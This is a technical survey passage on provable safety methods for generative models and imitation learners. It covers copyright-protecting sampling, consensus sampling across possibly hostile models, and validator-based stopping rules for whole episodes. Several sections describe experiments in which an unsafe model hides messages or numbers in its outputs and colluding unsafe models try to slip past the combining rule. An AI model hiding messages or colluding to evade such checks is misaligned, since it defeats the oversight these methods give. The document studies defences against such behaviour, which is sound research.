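The minimum rule comes from research on copyright. A generative model is also a policy, with the prompt as its situation and the whole output as its action. It may reproduce a copyrighted work from its training data. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, compare such a model with a "safe" model trained without that work. They call the first model near access-free if, for some small number of bits b, it gives no output more than 2^b times the probability that the safe model gives it. The model is then at most 2^b times as likely as the safe model to produce a copy.

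Vyas and colleagues split the training data so that each work appears in only one half, and they train one model on each half. Training a separate safe model for every protected work would take far too much compute. With the split, at least one of the two models, q₁ or q₂, was trained without any given work and can serve as the safe model for it. Their algorithm, CP-Δ, gives each output y a probability proportional to min(q₁(y), q₂(y)). It never abstains, because it scales the minima up until they sum to 1. The scaling multiplies each minimum by 1/(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the two models, so a copy of a work is at most 1/(1 − TV) times as likely as under the safe model.

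For example, suppose two models each recite a different memorised text half the time and otherwise behave identically. Neither model recites the other's text, so the minimum of their probabilities is zero for both texts, and the combined model never produces either. If a work may appear in up to j training items, splitting the data into j + 1 parts is enough to ensure that at least one part lacks it, and the combined model then takes the minimum over j + 1 models.

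Vyas and colleagues also consider using the geometric mean √(q₁q₂) instead of the minimum. The leftover probability is then the squared Hellinger distance, which is never larger than the total variation distance. At the yellow light, this lowers the leftover probability from 0.4 to 0.106, but the car would drive on with probability 0.22, more than twice as often as the demonstrator. The geometric mean bounds the logarithm of the likelihood ratio only on average, so a rare harmful action can become considerably more likely.

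For large models, nobody can compute the minimum over every possible output. A third algorithm, CP-k, avoids this by drawing an output from a model p trained on all the data. It accepts the output only if p gives it at most 2^b times the probability that each safe model does, and otherwise draws again. A smoother version accepts the output with probability equal to 2^b times the lowest probability any safe model gives it, divided by p's probability and capped at 1. Even with b = 0, the smoother version rejects a draw with probability at most the sum of the total variation distances from p to the safe models. If p is q₁, a single draw of this version with b = 0 is exactly the pointwise-minimum rule for two candidates.

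Vyas and colleagues tested CP-k on an image model trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. They added many copies of two images, which together made up about 2% of the training set. With b = 500 bits, the algorithm rejected 3.5% of outputs, and none of the 2,000 images they sampled from it was a copy. The formal guarantee allows copies to be 2^501 times as likely as under a safe model. Exact copies would still be very unlikely, because they roughly estimate that a safe model would produce any particular image with probability around 2^(−7680). That estimate doesn't cover near-copies, so the evidence against those is the sample of 2,000.

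### Consensus sampling

The pointwise minimum is fragile when there are many candidates, because a single one that gives probability zero to every sensible action makes the car abstain every time. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, avoid this by assuming that at least s of the k policies are safe, without knowing which. The others may be faulty or even hostile. Their algorithm works like this:

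1. Pick one of the k policies at random and draw an action from it.
2. Look up the probability that each policy gives to this action. Accept the action with probability equal to the average of the s smallest divided by the average of all k.
3. After a rejection, start again. After R rejections, abstain.

Let g(a) be the average of the s smallest probabilities that the k policies assign to action a, and let Z be the sum of g(a) over all actions. In each round, the algorithm draws an action a from the average of the k policies and accepts it with probability g(a) divided by a's average probability, so it returns a with probability g(a). A round succeeds with probability Z, and the algorithm abstains if all R rounds fail, which has probability (1 − Z)^R. With s = 1 and R = 1, this is the pointwise-minimum rule.

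Suppose three policies give action A the probabilities 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, and give action B the rest. With s = 2, the two smallest probabilities average 0.3 for A and 0.4 for B, so Z = 0.7.

| Rule | Takes A | Takes B | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise minimum | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.600 |
| Consensus sampling, R = 1 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
| Consensus sampling, R = 2 | 0.390 | 0.520 | 0.090 |
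| Consensus sampling, R = 3 | 0.417 | 0.556 | 0.027 |

For any set of harmful actions, the probability that the algorithm takes one is at most R times the average probability that the s safest policies give to that set. This is because each round adds at most g(a) to the probability of action a, and g(a) is at most the average probability of a over any s policies. The factor R is often larger than necessary. If A is the harmful action and R = 3, the bound is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, but the actual probability is 0.417. The exact worst-case factor is (1 − (1 − Z)^R)/Z, which is 1.39 here and at most 1/Z for any R.

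For an imitation learner, realizability guarantees only that one candidate is the demonstrator's, which justifies s = 1. If the designer sets s = 2 and every candidate except the demonstrator's drives through the icy bend at full speed, the two safest policies average a 50% chance of doing so. A larger s reduces abstention, but the designer has to argue that other candidates are safe too.

The risk bound holds whether or not most policies are safe, but a low abstention rate requires a safe majority. Let u = k − s be the number of policies that may be unsafe. Any group of u + 1 safe policies includes at least one whose probability for a given action ranks at or below the s-th smallest, because only u policies can rank above it. The s-th smallest probability is therefore at least the group's minimum, and Z is at least the group's overlap divided by s. If two of three policies are safe and overlap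 by 0.2, the abstention rate is at most 0.9^R. In the worked example, if the safe policies are those that take A with probabilities 0.7 and 0.5, their overlap is 0.8 and the bound for R = 3 is 21.6%. The exact rate is much lower, 2.7%, because the third policy also overlaps with them.

Kalai and colleagues prove that the trade-off is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other rule does at least as well on both worst-case risk and abstention rate. They measure worst-case risk by the largest ratio, over all actions and all sets of s policies, of the rule's probability for an action to the set's average probability for it. The result assumes that any action might be the harmful one. If a designer knows that braking is harmless, a rule that uses this fact can do better.

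The algorithm behaves exactly as if the safe policies had drawn R actions and the unsafe policies could affect only which of these, if any, it uses. With R = 3, the unsafe policies can influence a choice among four options (the three actions and abstaining), which amounts to two bits. This limit applies to each decision separately, so the effect can compound. In a drive, if each of ten bad decisions is up to 1.39 times as likely as under the safe policies, the whole sequence can be up to 27 times as likely. The pointwise minimum avoids this compounding because its factor is 1 at every step.

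### When the baseline answers in place of an abstention

These bounds treat abstaining as harmless. If a baseline acts instead, and causes harm with probability β in the same situation, the total risk of consensus sampling is at most

R · (average risk of the s safest policies) + (1 − Z)^R · β.

If the pointwise-minimum rule hands over to the demonstrator when it abstains, the total risk is at most (1 + abstention probability) times the demonstrator's own risk, so at most double. Suppose driving on at the yellow light is the harmful action. The car drives on with probability 0.1, and the demonstrator takes over with probability 0.4 and then drives on in a tenth of those cases. The total risk is 0.14, compared with 0.1 if the demonstrator had driven throughout. The extra 0.04 arises because the demonstrator makes a fresh choice after the handover, when the car has already had one chance to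 drive on.

If the s safest policies have an average risk of ε, an action that consensus sampling accepts is harmful with probability at most ε/Z. Another round is therefore worthwhile if ε/Z is below the baseline's risk, β. For example, if ε = 0.1%, β = 1% and Z = 0.7, accepted actions are harmful at most 0.14% of the time, so the car should keep trying. If Z is instead 0.01, the bound rises to 10%, but handing over to the baseline after one unsuccessful round keeps the total risk below 1.1%. Because low overlap triggers the handover, the relevant β is the baseline's risk in situations where the policies diverge.

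### Two small experiments

Kalai and colleagues tested their algorithm on strings of 64 zeros and ones. One safe source chose each digit by a fair coin flip, and another chose ones with probability 0.52. A third, unsafe source hid a message of 1 to 16 bits in its strings. The algorithm ran with s = 2 and one to five rounds, for 20,000 trials per setting. A string counted as unsafe if it contained the message. A fair coin produces a one-bit message by chance half the time and a 16-bit message once in 65,536 strings. As the theory predicts, the algorithm suppressed longer messages much more strongly, and extra rounds reduced abstention. The two safe sources overlap by about 0.87, which implies an abstention rate for long messages of about 56% with one round and 6% with five.

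Another experiment used the image generator Janus-Pro-7B with 30 prompts. Two sources were ordinary, and the third hid a 20-digit number in images that looked normal. Picking a source at random would return an image with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling with s = 2 returned none in 30 attempts at any setting. The abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to 23%, 10% and then 0% with four. Because there were only 30 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the unsafe rate reaches 12%.

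This was an easy test, and the paper presents it only as a sanity check. The unsafe source gave probability one to its own image and zero to everything else, so its images stood out when the algorithm compared probabilities. The two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped perfectly. Z is then about one half, and the expected abstention rates are 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%, consistent with the results. The experiment does not show how often the algorithm would abstain with safe models that differ from one another.

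### Overlap shrinks with length

Small differences between policies add up over a long sequence of actions. Suppose one policy chooses between two actions with probabilities (0.5, 0.5) at every step and another with probabilities (0.6, 0.4), each step independent of the rest. They overlap by 0.9 on one step. Over n steps their overlap is at most the sum of √(pq) over all sequences, because the smaller of two numbers never exceeds their geometric mean. This sum multiplies across independent steps, which gives

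(√0.30 + √0.20)^n ≈ 0.9949^n.

The overlap is therefore at most 0.60 after 100 steps and 0.006 after 1,000; the true values are about 0.31 and 0.0014. After 1,000 steps, consensus sampling needs hundreds of rounds to produce an output, and its worst-case risk factor grows with the number of rounds.

Applying the minimum rule separately at each step is much worse. The car would abstain with probability 0.1 every time, and it would complete 100 steps only about once in 38,000 attempts. A rule that compares whole sequences does better because one policy's higher probability at one step can offset its lower probability at another. But it needs to see the sequence before deciding. A language model can write a full answer and then withhold it, whereas a car can't take back the last minute of driving. (A car can instead keep a running total of squared Hellinger distances, as a later section explains.)

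Vyas and colleagues measured this loss for real language models. They trained two models with 350 million parameters on separate halves of a text collection and combined them one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The predictions improved slightly, and the loss averaged 0.228 bits per token. If every token had this average loss and the combined model abstained instead of rescaling, it would finish a 100-token text about once in seven million attempts. For models with 125 million parameters, the loss was 0.508 bits per token.

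Vyas and colleagues rescale at each token, so their combined model always finishes, but its guarantee is weaker. After 100 tokens, a copy may become about 2^23 times more likely. They argue that this is acceptable because a safe model's chance of producing a particular text falls much faster, by about 3.2 bits per token. This argument depends on these averages also holding for the protected text. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a near access-free model can still enable verbatim copying, and points out that the definition gives no guarantee when someone uses many prompts.

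Differences between policies can be correlated across steps. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a good language model will probably continue a text in the punctuation style the text began with, even if the model would rarely have started with that style itself. Two models that differ in punctuation may then lose overlap once instead of at every comma. Overlap also tends to be higher when there are few possible answers, as with a yes-or-no question. For a car, this favours comparing policies on a choice between a few manoeuvres rather than on thousands of small steering movements.

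### Ways to abstain less

The simplest way to reduce abstention is to accept samples more often. Kalai and colleagues describe a version of consensus sampling that multiplies the acceptance probability by 2^L, up to a maximum of 1, but this also multiplies the risk bound by 2^L. They justify this on the grounds that an adversary who doesn't know the safe policies may find it hard to exploit the slack. That may hold for an adversary, but it gives little reassurance about an imitation learner whose candidates are wrong by accident.

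Designers can also try to make the policies more alike. Kalai and colleagues suggest building the system around a small, trusted model. Larger models could supply short hints or check its answers, or developers could train them to stay close to it. But the small model then limits what the system can do, and making the policies similar may also give them the same faults. Many current language models fail on the same adversarial prompts, and no comparison between models can detect a fault they all share. Similarly, policies trained on the same dry-road recordings may all treat ice as wet asphalt.

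Some methods control the sequence as a whole without abstaining. *Strong Copyright Protection for Language Models via Adaptive Model Fusion* (2024) adjusts the weights given to two models as the text grows, so that the text so far stays about equally likely under both. In its examples, the output contains substantially less memorised text than the output of token-by-token CP-Δ. But an output's probabilities under the two models can be equal because both are very low, so the balance alone does not limit the probability of a bad output as the minimum does.

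*Anchored Decoding* (2026) combines a safe model with a more capable, riskier one and sets a budget for how far the result may diverge from the safe model over the whole text. *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (Vijayavallabh, 2026) shows that such a budget guarantees nothing about a text if the budget is at least as large as the text's "surprisal", which is minus the logarithm of the safe model's probability for it. At the recommended setting of 3 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), a 200-token answer has a budget of 600 nats. A typical protected passage of 50 tokens has a surprisal of only about 160 nats, so the budget guarantees nothing about that passage. At 0.5 nats per token there is a guarantee, but it still allows the passage to appear with probability 0.63.

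Vijayavallabh proposes drawing n complete outputs from the safe model and releasing one of them, chosen in any way. Because the safe model must have drawn the released output, any output is at most n times as likely as under the safe model, whatever its length. With n = 64, the bound for the typical 50-token passage is below 10^(−67). The method gives up the riskier model's abilities, since it chooses only among the safe model's outputs. On a server that holds only the safe model, the draws take 21.8 times as long as anchored decoding, and with equal computing power the output is worse. A car could similarly choose the best of n plans from a trusted, cautious policy, which would at most multiply that policy's risk by n, but it would never drive better than the cautious policy's best plan.

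*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) removes abstention from consensus sampling. Its algorithm, Reliable Consensus Sampling, stores the outputs it rejects. After R rejections, it selects at most s of them, those with the highest acceptance probabilities. For each selected output, it adds up the k − s highest probabilities that the policies assign to it, and it returns the output with the largest sum. The risk bound is the same as for a baseline that answers whenever consensus sampling would abstain, except that β is now the probability that the output returned after R rejections is harmful.

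The paper treats the added term as negligible because (1 − Z)^R shrinks exponentially with R, but the term is negligible only if R is much larger than 1/Z. For the two safe policies above after 1,000 steps, together with a third that gives their sequences probability zero, Z is about 0.0007. Even with 100 rounds, the last-resort choice then supplies more than 90% of the outputs. If Z is zero, which is when a car on ice most needs to defer, the last-resort choice supplies all of the outputs and nothing bounds their risk.

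In the paper's experiments, which used 8,000 repetitions and simulated unsafe models, Reliable Consensus Sampling returned an output from a safe model 82.9% of the time when unsafe models were in the minority, compared with 20.4% for ordinary consensus sampling. Ordinary consensus sampling abstained 71.8% of the time and returned an unsafe model's output the remaining 7.8%. Reliable Consensus Sampling never abstained, and it returned an unsafe model's output 17.1% of the time, more than twice as often. When the unsafe models colluded, the rates of unsafe-model output were 15.6% for ordinary consensus sampling and 32.1% for Reliable Consensus Sampling.

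So the better choice depends on what happens after an abstention. With unsafe models in the minority, ordinary consensus sampling followed by a handover gives fewer bad outcomes if the baseline fails in less than about 13% of the cases it receives. With collusion, the break-even point is about 20%. Both figures count every output from an unsafe model as bad, as the paper's own measure does. Abstaining is better for a car that can reliably pull over, but answering every time may be better for a chatbot with nobody to hand over to. In a compromise version, also from the paper, the algorithm flips a coin after R rejections to decide whether to abstain or make the last-resort choice. This halves both the abstentions and the added risk.

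## Stopping rules for whole episodes, built from a few validators

Most of the rules so far treat each decision separately, but one early mistake in a drive can take the car somewhere that no demonstration covers. Rejectron compares a policy with its rivals on unlabelled test cases. Goel and colleagues extend it to whole drives, calling the problem selective imitation and their algorithm SeqRejectron. The basic version of SeqRejectron assumes that every policy, including the demonstrator's, is deterministic (the next section covers stochastic policies).

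### Two environments and two kinds of recording

The learner has m demonstrations from the training environment M, which show both situations and actions. It also has n recordings of the same demonstrator in the test environment N, but these show only the situations, like the dashcam footage in the Rejectron example. Goel and colleagues also give the example of a hospital that wants to use a sepsis treatment policy from another hospital's intensive care unit. The intensive care unit records everything, but the hospital that wants the policy has no precise records of doses.

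M and N have the same possible situations, actions and costs but different dynamics, so braking equally hard in the same situation can lead to a different next situation in each. The learner doesn't know either environment's dynamics and never observes the costs.

Completeness limits the stopping rate, which is how often the car stops early when it drives itself in M. Soundness limits the stopped regret, which is the car's expected cost in N before the rule stops it, minus the demonstrator's expected cost before the same rule would stop the demonstrator. C_max is the largest possible total cost of a drive. If a crash has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, C_max is 1 and the stopped regret is the car's extra probability of crashing before the rule stops it.

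### Why a separate rule for each step needs too much data

One could run Rejectron separately for each of the H steps, since every recorded drive supplies one example per step. If the rule for each step has tolerance γ, it defers on at most a fraction γ of the demonstrator's training situations at that step. On an equal mixture of training and test situations, it lets an error through at most a fraction γ of the time, so the rate of such errors on either the training or the test situations alone is at most 2γ.

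On a dry road, the rule defers with probability at most γ at each step. With probability at most 2γ, the car instead makes an error that the rule misses, which can lead to situations where the rule defers later. Over H steps, the probability that either happens is at most 3Hγ. On ice, the probability of a missed error during the drive is at most 2Hγ, and the resulting loss is at most C_max.

Keeping both the stopping rate and the regret below ε therefore requires a γ of order ε/(H·C_max) when C_max is at least 1. Rejectron's data requirement grows with 1/γ², so the number of drives needed is of order

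H²·C_max²·log|Π| / ε².

For a drive of 1,000 steps, H² is a million. The factor comes from allowing for the worst case, in which the errors at different steps all fall in different drives. A rule for whole drives only has to limit the fraction of drives that contain a missed error, however many steps they have.

### Stopping at the first disagreement

SeqRejectron works like this:

1. Keep every policy in Π that matches all m demonstrations at every step.
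2. Choose any of these survivors as the acting policy, π₀.
3. Use the n test recordings to choose a small set of survivors as validators.
4. Drive with π₀, and stop at the first situation in which any validator would act differently.

Using every survivor as a validator would give the unanimity rule, which never errs but may stop far too often. With only a few validators, the car stops less often, but the validators may miss a mistake. They need to stop the car no later than the first situation in which π₀ departs from the demonstrator.

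Until that first departure, the car and the demonstrator take the same actions, so in any given environment they produce the same stretches of driving with the same probabilities. The recordings of the demonstrator on ice therefore show what the car would encounter there before its first mistake, and the learner can use them to test a stopping rule without sending the car onto the ice.

Suppose a dashcam video shows a car slowing down as it approaches an icy bend. The acting policy would keep its usual speed, while some of the other surviving policies would brake 50 metres before the bend and others 20 metres before. A person watching could probably infer when the driver braked, but SeqRejectron can't, because it has no model of how cars respond to braking on ice. It uses the video only to find where the surviving policies would disagree.

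### Why a few validators are enough

For each survivor and each test recording, the learner records the first step at which the survivor would act differently from π₀, or H + 1 if there is no such step. Under realizability, one of the survivors is the demonstrator's policy, but it is unknown which one. The validators should therefore rarely be late compared with any survivor, meaning that the survivor rarely departs from π₀ strictly before all the validators do.

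Suppose an opponent draws a survivor at random from a distribution p that the learner knows, and the learner draws K validators independently from the same p. On any given recording, each of these K + 1 policies is equally likely to be strictly the first to depart from π₀. At most one of them can be strictly first, so the probability that it is the opponent's policy is at most 1/(K + 1). With 19 validators, the opponent's policy departs before all of them on at most 5% of the recordings on average.

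The learner has to choose its validators without knowing p. Consider a game in which the opponent picks a survivor, the learner picks a set of K validators, and both may choose at random. The learner's loss is the fraction of recordings on which its validators are late. If the learner knows p, it can keep its expected loss to 1/(K + 1). Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that it can do just as well by committing to its best random strategy first. So there is a single distribution over sets of K validators that keeps the expected loss to 1/(K + 1) against every opponent, including one that always picks the demonstrator's policy.

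The number of validators depends only on how often a late stop is acceptable, not on the length of the drive, the number of situations or the size of Π.

The learner does sometimes have to randomise. Suppose that there are three test recordings, and that three survivors first depart from π₀ at these steps:

| Recording | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 2 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
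| 3 | 20 | 30 | 10 |

If the learner uses A as its only validator and C is the demonstrator's policy, the validator is late on recordings 2 and 3. B and C are also each late on two recordings against some other policy. No fixed choice therefore guarantees the lemma's bound for K = 1, which is an average of at most one half. If the learner instead picks A, B or C with equal probability, its validator is late on a third of the recordings on average, whichever of the three is the demonstrator's.

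Even if the average rate of late stops is low, a single set of validators drawn from the distribution may have a high rate. Goel and colleagues therefore use a distribution whose average rate is at most η/2. By Markov's inequality, a set drawn from it is late on more than a fraction η of the recordings with probability at most one half. They draw several sets independently and combine them. Since the car stops as soon as any validator disagrees, the combined set is late on more than a fraction η only if each individual set is. With seven sets, the probability of this is at most 1 in 128.

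### The guarantee with numbers

Let k be log₂(5/δ), rounded up, which is the number of sets the learner draws. Each set contains 2/η validators, also rounded up. Define

Z = (k·⌈2/η⌉ + 1)·log|Π| + log(5/δ).

Goel and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

stopping rate ≤ 2Z/m,

stopped regret ≤ C_max·(η + √(2ηZ/n) + 3Z/n).

This leaves out a small extra term for the error in computing the distribution of validators.

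The bound on the stopping rate comes from the survival argument. The acting policy and all the validators match the demonstrations, so the rule fires on none of the m recorded dry drives. Choosing an acting policy and K validators from Π gives at most |Π|^(K+1) possible rules. Z is large enough for the argument to hold for all of them at once, so the rule very probably fires on at most a fraction Z/m of the demonstrator's dry drives. The same argument gives a bound of Z/m on the fraction of dry drives where π₀ departs from the demonstrator before the rule fires. When the car drives itself, its stopping rate is at most the sum of these two bounds, 2Z/m.

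To bound the regret, Goel and colleagues separate drives in which the rule fires in time from those in which it is late. When it fires in time, the car has done exactly what the demonstrator would have done up to the stop, so it has incurred no extra cost. A late stop adds at most C_max. The combined validators are late on at most a fraction η of the n test recordings, and the bound's other two terms allow for the difference between this sample and all drives in N.

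For a class of about 22,000 policies (log|Π| = 10), with δ = 0.05 and η = 0.1, the learner draws seven sets of 20 validators, or 140 in total. Then Z = 141 × 10 + 4.6, or about 1,415. Lowering the bound on the stopping rate to 5% takes about 57,000 demonstrations.

With 57,000 test recordings as well, the regret bound is about 25% of C_max. The tolerance η accounts for 10 percentage points of this, and the rest comes from sampling error. This is a weak guarantee, because if the only cost is 1 for a crash, the car could be up to 25 percentage points more likely than the demonstrator to crash before stopping. The designer could get both bounds down to 5% by setting η = 0.02, but this would need about 281,000 demonstrations and 1.35 million test recordings.

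A smaller η reduces late stops but requires more validators, each of which may cause false alarms on dry roads. With equal numbers of demonstrations and test recordings, balancing late stops against false alarms gives a stopping rate and a regret (as a fraction of C_max) of order √(log|Π|/n), up to logarithmic factors. Halving both the stopping rate and the regret takes about four times as much data. Goldwasser and colleagues' lower bound for single decisions implies that no algorithm can improve on this rate for every class.

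For the class of about a million policies, the unanimity rule's bound required 72.7 million demonstrations to reduce deferral in single decisions to 1%. SeqRejectron's bound with η = 0.1 requires far fewer, about 392,000, for whole drives. But the designer has to accept some late stops and collect recordings from the test environment.

### When the bound is independent of length

The episode length H doesn't appear in either formula, but it can still enter through C_max or log|Π|.

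If the only cost is a single charge for a crash, C_max stays at 1 however long the drive is. If the car instead pays for every second of delay, C_max may be as large as H. Keeping the total regret below a fixed ε then requires late stops on less than a fraction ε/H of drives, and the data requirement grows with H² again. (The step-by-step method does even worse here, since its H² is multiplied by C_max², which gives H⁴.)

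Episode length can also matter through the policy class. If one neural network maps situations to actions at every step, log|Π| doesn't depend on the length of the drive. If each step has its own policy, chosen from a separate class, log|Π| is the sum of the logarithms for each step. With 1,000 steps and log|Πₕ| = 10 for each, log|Π| is 10,000, and the number of demonstrations rises from 57,000 to about 56 million.

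Even in the favourable case, the bound depends on the number of drives recorded, not their length. Getting the stopping rate per drive down to 5% takes as many ten-hour demonstrations as ten-minute ones, so the designer has to record 60 times as much driving for the longer drives. The result per hour is also better, because the car then completes at least 95% of ten-hour drives without stopping.

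### Finding the validators

The minimax theorem proves that a suitable distribution of validators exists but doesn't provide one. Goel and colleagues approximate one by simulating the game over many rounds. Every survivor starts with the same weight. In each round, they draw a set of K validators according to the weights and score every survivor by the fraction of test recordings on which the validators are late compared with it. They then increase the weights of the survivors with high scores, so that policies the current validators miss are more likely to become validators later. After T rounds, they pick one of the T sets at random each time they need validators.

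This works because Hedge, the method for updating the weights, has low regret, meaning that over many rounds the opponent does almost as well as if it had picked the best single survivor from the start. In each round, the validators and the opponent's policy come from the same distribution, so the opponent's expected score is at most 1/(K + 1). Therefore, no single survivor can have an average score much above 1/(K + 1).

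The excess over the ideal average shrinks like √(log|Π|/T). In the worked example, getting it below 0.01 takes about 359,000 rounds, and the η in the regret bound then becomes 0.12 instead of 0.1. This is feasible for 22,000 policies, since a computer has to work out only once where each policy departs from π₀ on each recording. It isn't feasible for a neural network with a million weights, because there are too many possible policies to list.

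For large classes, Goel and colleagues replace the explicit weights with a search. In each round, they add random noise to the scores and look for the surviving policy with the highest total. This is a form of multiple-instance learning, in which examples are grouped into bags and a bag is positive if at least one item in it is positive. Each bag contains the situations in the first c steps of a test recording, and a policy makes the bag positive if it disagrees with π₀ in any of them. The search must find the policy that matches all the demonstrations and whose positive bags have the highest total value.

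If such a program exists for the class, the number of calls to it is polynomial, but the proven bound is very large. The regret over T rounds is of order nH√T, so reaching an excess of ξ takes on the order of (nH/ξ)² rounds. For 57,000 recordings of 1,000 steps each and ξ = 0.05, that is about 10¹⁸ rounds. This bound grows with the square of the drive's length, even though the data requirement doesn't depend on length. The method may converge much faster in practice, but the theory doesn't establish that.

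Goel and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-instance learning is an unusual task and that suitable programs may not be available. The step-by-step method needs only a more standard learning program, but it needs more data by the factor H². They leave open whether any algorithm can avoid both problems. Their experiment used a shortcut that the theorem does not cover. They sampled policies that roughly fitted the demonstrations, then chose three validators one at a time, each time taking the candidate that disagreed most with the acting policy on the test recordings.

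### How often the car stops on ice

As with single decisions, there is no general limit on how often the car stops on ice. If two survivors disagree about how to approach an icy bend and every test drive includes one, the car has to stop on every drive to protect against both possibilities.

Goel and colleagues can bound the stopping rate in N if the two environments are similar. Let D be the total variation distance between the sequences of situations that the demonstrator encounters in M and in N. With high probability, the stopping rate in N is at most

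Z/m + D + η + √(2ηZ/n) + 3Z/n.

The first two terms correspond to the bound for single decisions. The other terms allow for drives where the car leaves the demonstrator's path before the validators react. With 57,000 recordings of each kind, the bound is D plus about 27 percentage points.

D is a distance between whole sequences, so it can be large even if the environments differ only slightly at each step. Suppose the recorded situations include the wind, and at each step a gust comes from the left with probability 0.5 in training and 0.6 in the test, independently of everything else. D is about 0.69 after 100 steps and above 0.99 after 1,000. The bound becomes useless even if all the policies ignore the wind, in which case the wind never triggers a stop. Goel and colleagues suggest that partial knowledge of how the environments differ, such as a limit on the likelihood ratio, could give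 a tighter bound.

The regret guarantee holds even when the environments aren't similar, but only if the test recordings are representative. If the recordings come from gentle winter roads and the car is then sent over a mountain pass, the validators may be late there much more often than the theorem allows.

### When no policy in the class matches the demonstrator

Goel and colleagues designed a variant of SeqRejectron that does not require realizability. Its error depends on Δ, the larger of the chances in M and in N that the best policy in the class departs from the demonstrator at some point in a drive.

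The acting policy is now the one that departs from the demonstrator in the fewest recorded drives. Any policy in Π can be a validator, but both players are penalized for contradicting the demonstrations. The opponent's penalty is Λ times the fraction of demonstrations its policy contradicts, and the learner's is Λ times the average of this fraction over its K validators. When the learner draws its validators from the opponent's own distribution, the two penalties cancel on average, so the symmetry argument still gives 1/(K + 1).

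With unlimited data, the bounds become

stopping rate ≤ (K + 1)·Δ + 1/Λ,

stopped regret ≤ C_max·(Δ + ΛΔ + 1/K).

Adding validators makes late stops rarer, but each one added may disagree with the acting policy on dry roads only because no policy in the class is exactly right. A heavier penalty Λ excludes validators that fit the demonstrations badly. But too heavy a penalty may also exclude the policy closest to the demonstrator, since that policy may fit the dry-road data slightly worse than the acting policy does.

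The best compromise is to set K and Λ to about 1/√Δ, which makes both bounds roughly 2√Δ. If Δ is 1%, ten validators bound the stopping rate at 21% and the regret at 21% of C_max. Bounds of 2% require a Δ of about 0.01%, so some policy in the class must reproduce the demonstrator's entire drive in 9,999 cases out of 10,000. For single decisions, Goldwasser and colleagues found a lower limit that also grows with the square root of the mismatch, so a better algorithm is unlikely to help much.

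Sampling error from finite data also adds a good deal to the stopping rate. For the class with log|Π| = 10 and ten validators, the learner needs about 11 million demonstrations to reduce that addition to 5 percentage points. The guarantee also holds only on average over the random choice of validators. In the realizable case, the learner combined several sets of validators to protect against an unlucky draw, but here that would multiply the false alarms caused by the mismatch.

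A designer may also have no way to estimate Δ. The demonstrations show only how well the policies match the demonstrator on dry roads, and the test recordings from icy roads contain no actions to compare against. If no policy in the class matches the demonstrator on ice, Δ is close to 1 and the guarantee is empty, even if the class fits the demonstrations perfectly.

The same method allows the demonstrators in training and in the test to be different. In an example from Goel and colleagues, one expert drives a simulated car for the training demonstrations, and the test uses dashcam recordings from many other drivers. The bounds keep the same form if a single policy in the class is close to both the expert in the simulator and the drivers on the road, and regret is then measured relative to the drivers on the road. However, the theorem treats these drivers as one deterministic policy, while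 real drivers brake at different distances from the same bend. The more they differ, the larger Δ becomes.

### Assuming a simple reward instead of a simple demonstrator

A demonstrator's behaviour can be hard to model even when the task is simple. A driver may pass a pothole on the left one day and on the right the next, for no reason that a policy class could capture. It may be easier to describe which actions are acceptable. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) do this for single decisions in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*. Their main application is a language model's answers to questions. They assume that the true reward function belongs to a known finite class R and make no assumption about how the demonstrator chooses among acceptable actions.

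If the demonstrator always acts optimally, this assumption is weaker than realizability. For each policy in a policy class, we can define a reward function that accepts exactly the actions the policy might take, so the resulting reward class is no larger than the policy class. But a single reward function that accepts two actions is compatible with infinitely many policies, since the demonstrator may mix the two in any proportion and vary that proportion between situations.

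Choosing the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable can fail badly. Suppose there are 20 possible actions and two possible reward functions. Ten actions are acceptable under the first and eleven under the second, with only one in common, and the demonstrator always takes that one. If the learner assumes that the demonstrator picks evenly among acceptable actions, the recorded action has a probability of 1/10 under the first function and 1/11 under the second, so the learner always prefers the first, however many demonstrations it sees. If the second is correct, the learner picks evenly among ten actions, only one of which is acceptable, and is wrong 90% of the time.

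Joshi and colleagues avoid this by keeping a weight on every reward function. In each situation, the learner takes the action whose accepting reward functions have the largest total weight, then sees the demonstrator's action. It discards every reward function that rejects the demonstrator's action and doubles the weight of each remaining one that rejects the learner's own action.

The learner's action had at least as much weight as the demonstrator's, so doubling adds no more weight than discarding removes, and the total never grows. Each time the learner makes a mistake, the weight of the true reward function doubles. That weight starts at 1 and cannot exceed the initial total of |R|, so the learner makes at most log₂|R| mistakes. For a million reward functions, that is about 20. The learner needs no information about which of its actions were mistakes.

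To obtain a policy from a fixed set of m demonstrations, Joshi and colleagues run through the data once and save the policy from each step. For each new situation they then use one of the saved policies, chosen at random. If the demonstrator is optimal, this policy falls short by at most

(16·log|R| + 12·log(2/δ)) / m

with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million reward functions and δ = 0.05, about 27,000 demonstrations bring this down to 1%. If the demonstrator is not optimal, the error may shrink only like 1/√m.

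Joshi and colleagues' analysis of a simpler algorithm suggests a deferral rule, although they don't let the learner abstain. The learner acts if some action is acceptable under every reward function not yet ruled out, and otherwise it defers to the demonstrator. If the demonstrator always acts acceptably, the rule never makes a mistake. Each deferral rules out at least one reward function, because no action is acceptable under all the remaining ones, so there are at most |R| − 1 deferrals.

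A rule that compares reward functions could avoid some of the stops that validators cause. SeqRejectron may stop the car because two policies pass a pothole on different sides, even though either side is acceptable. A learner that compares reward functions could pick a side and drive on. It might also handle the icy bend. The dry-road data do not show whether full speed is acceptable there, but the car can still slow down if slowing down is acceptable under every surviving reward function.

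The algorithm could not run on a realistic car as it stands. It stores a separate weight for every reward function in the class, which is impossible if the class consists of neural networks. Joshi and colleagues can extend their results to sequences by treating the whole sequence as one action, but only if each action has a deterministic outcome, which excludes cases like braking on ice.

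## Stochastic policies and handing over control mid-episode

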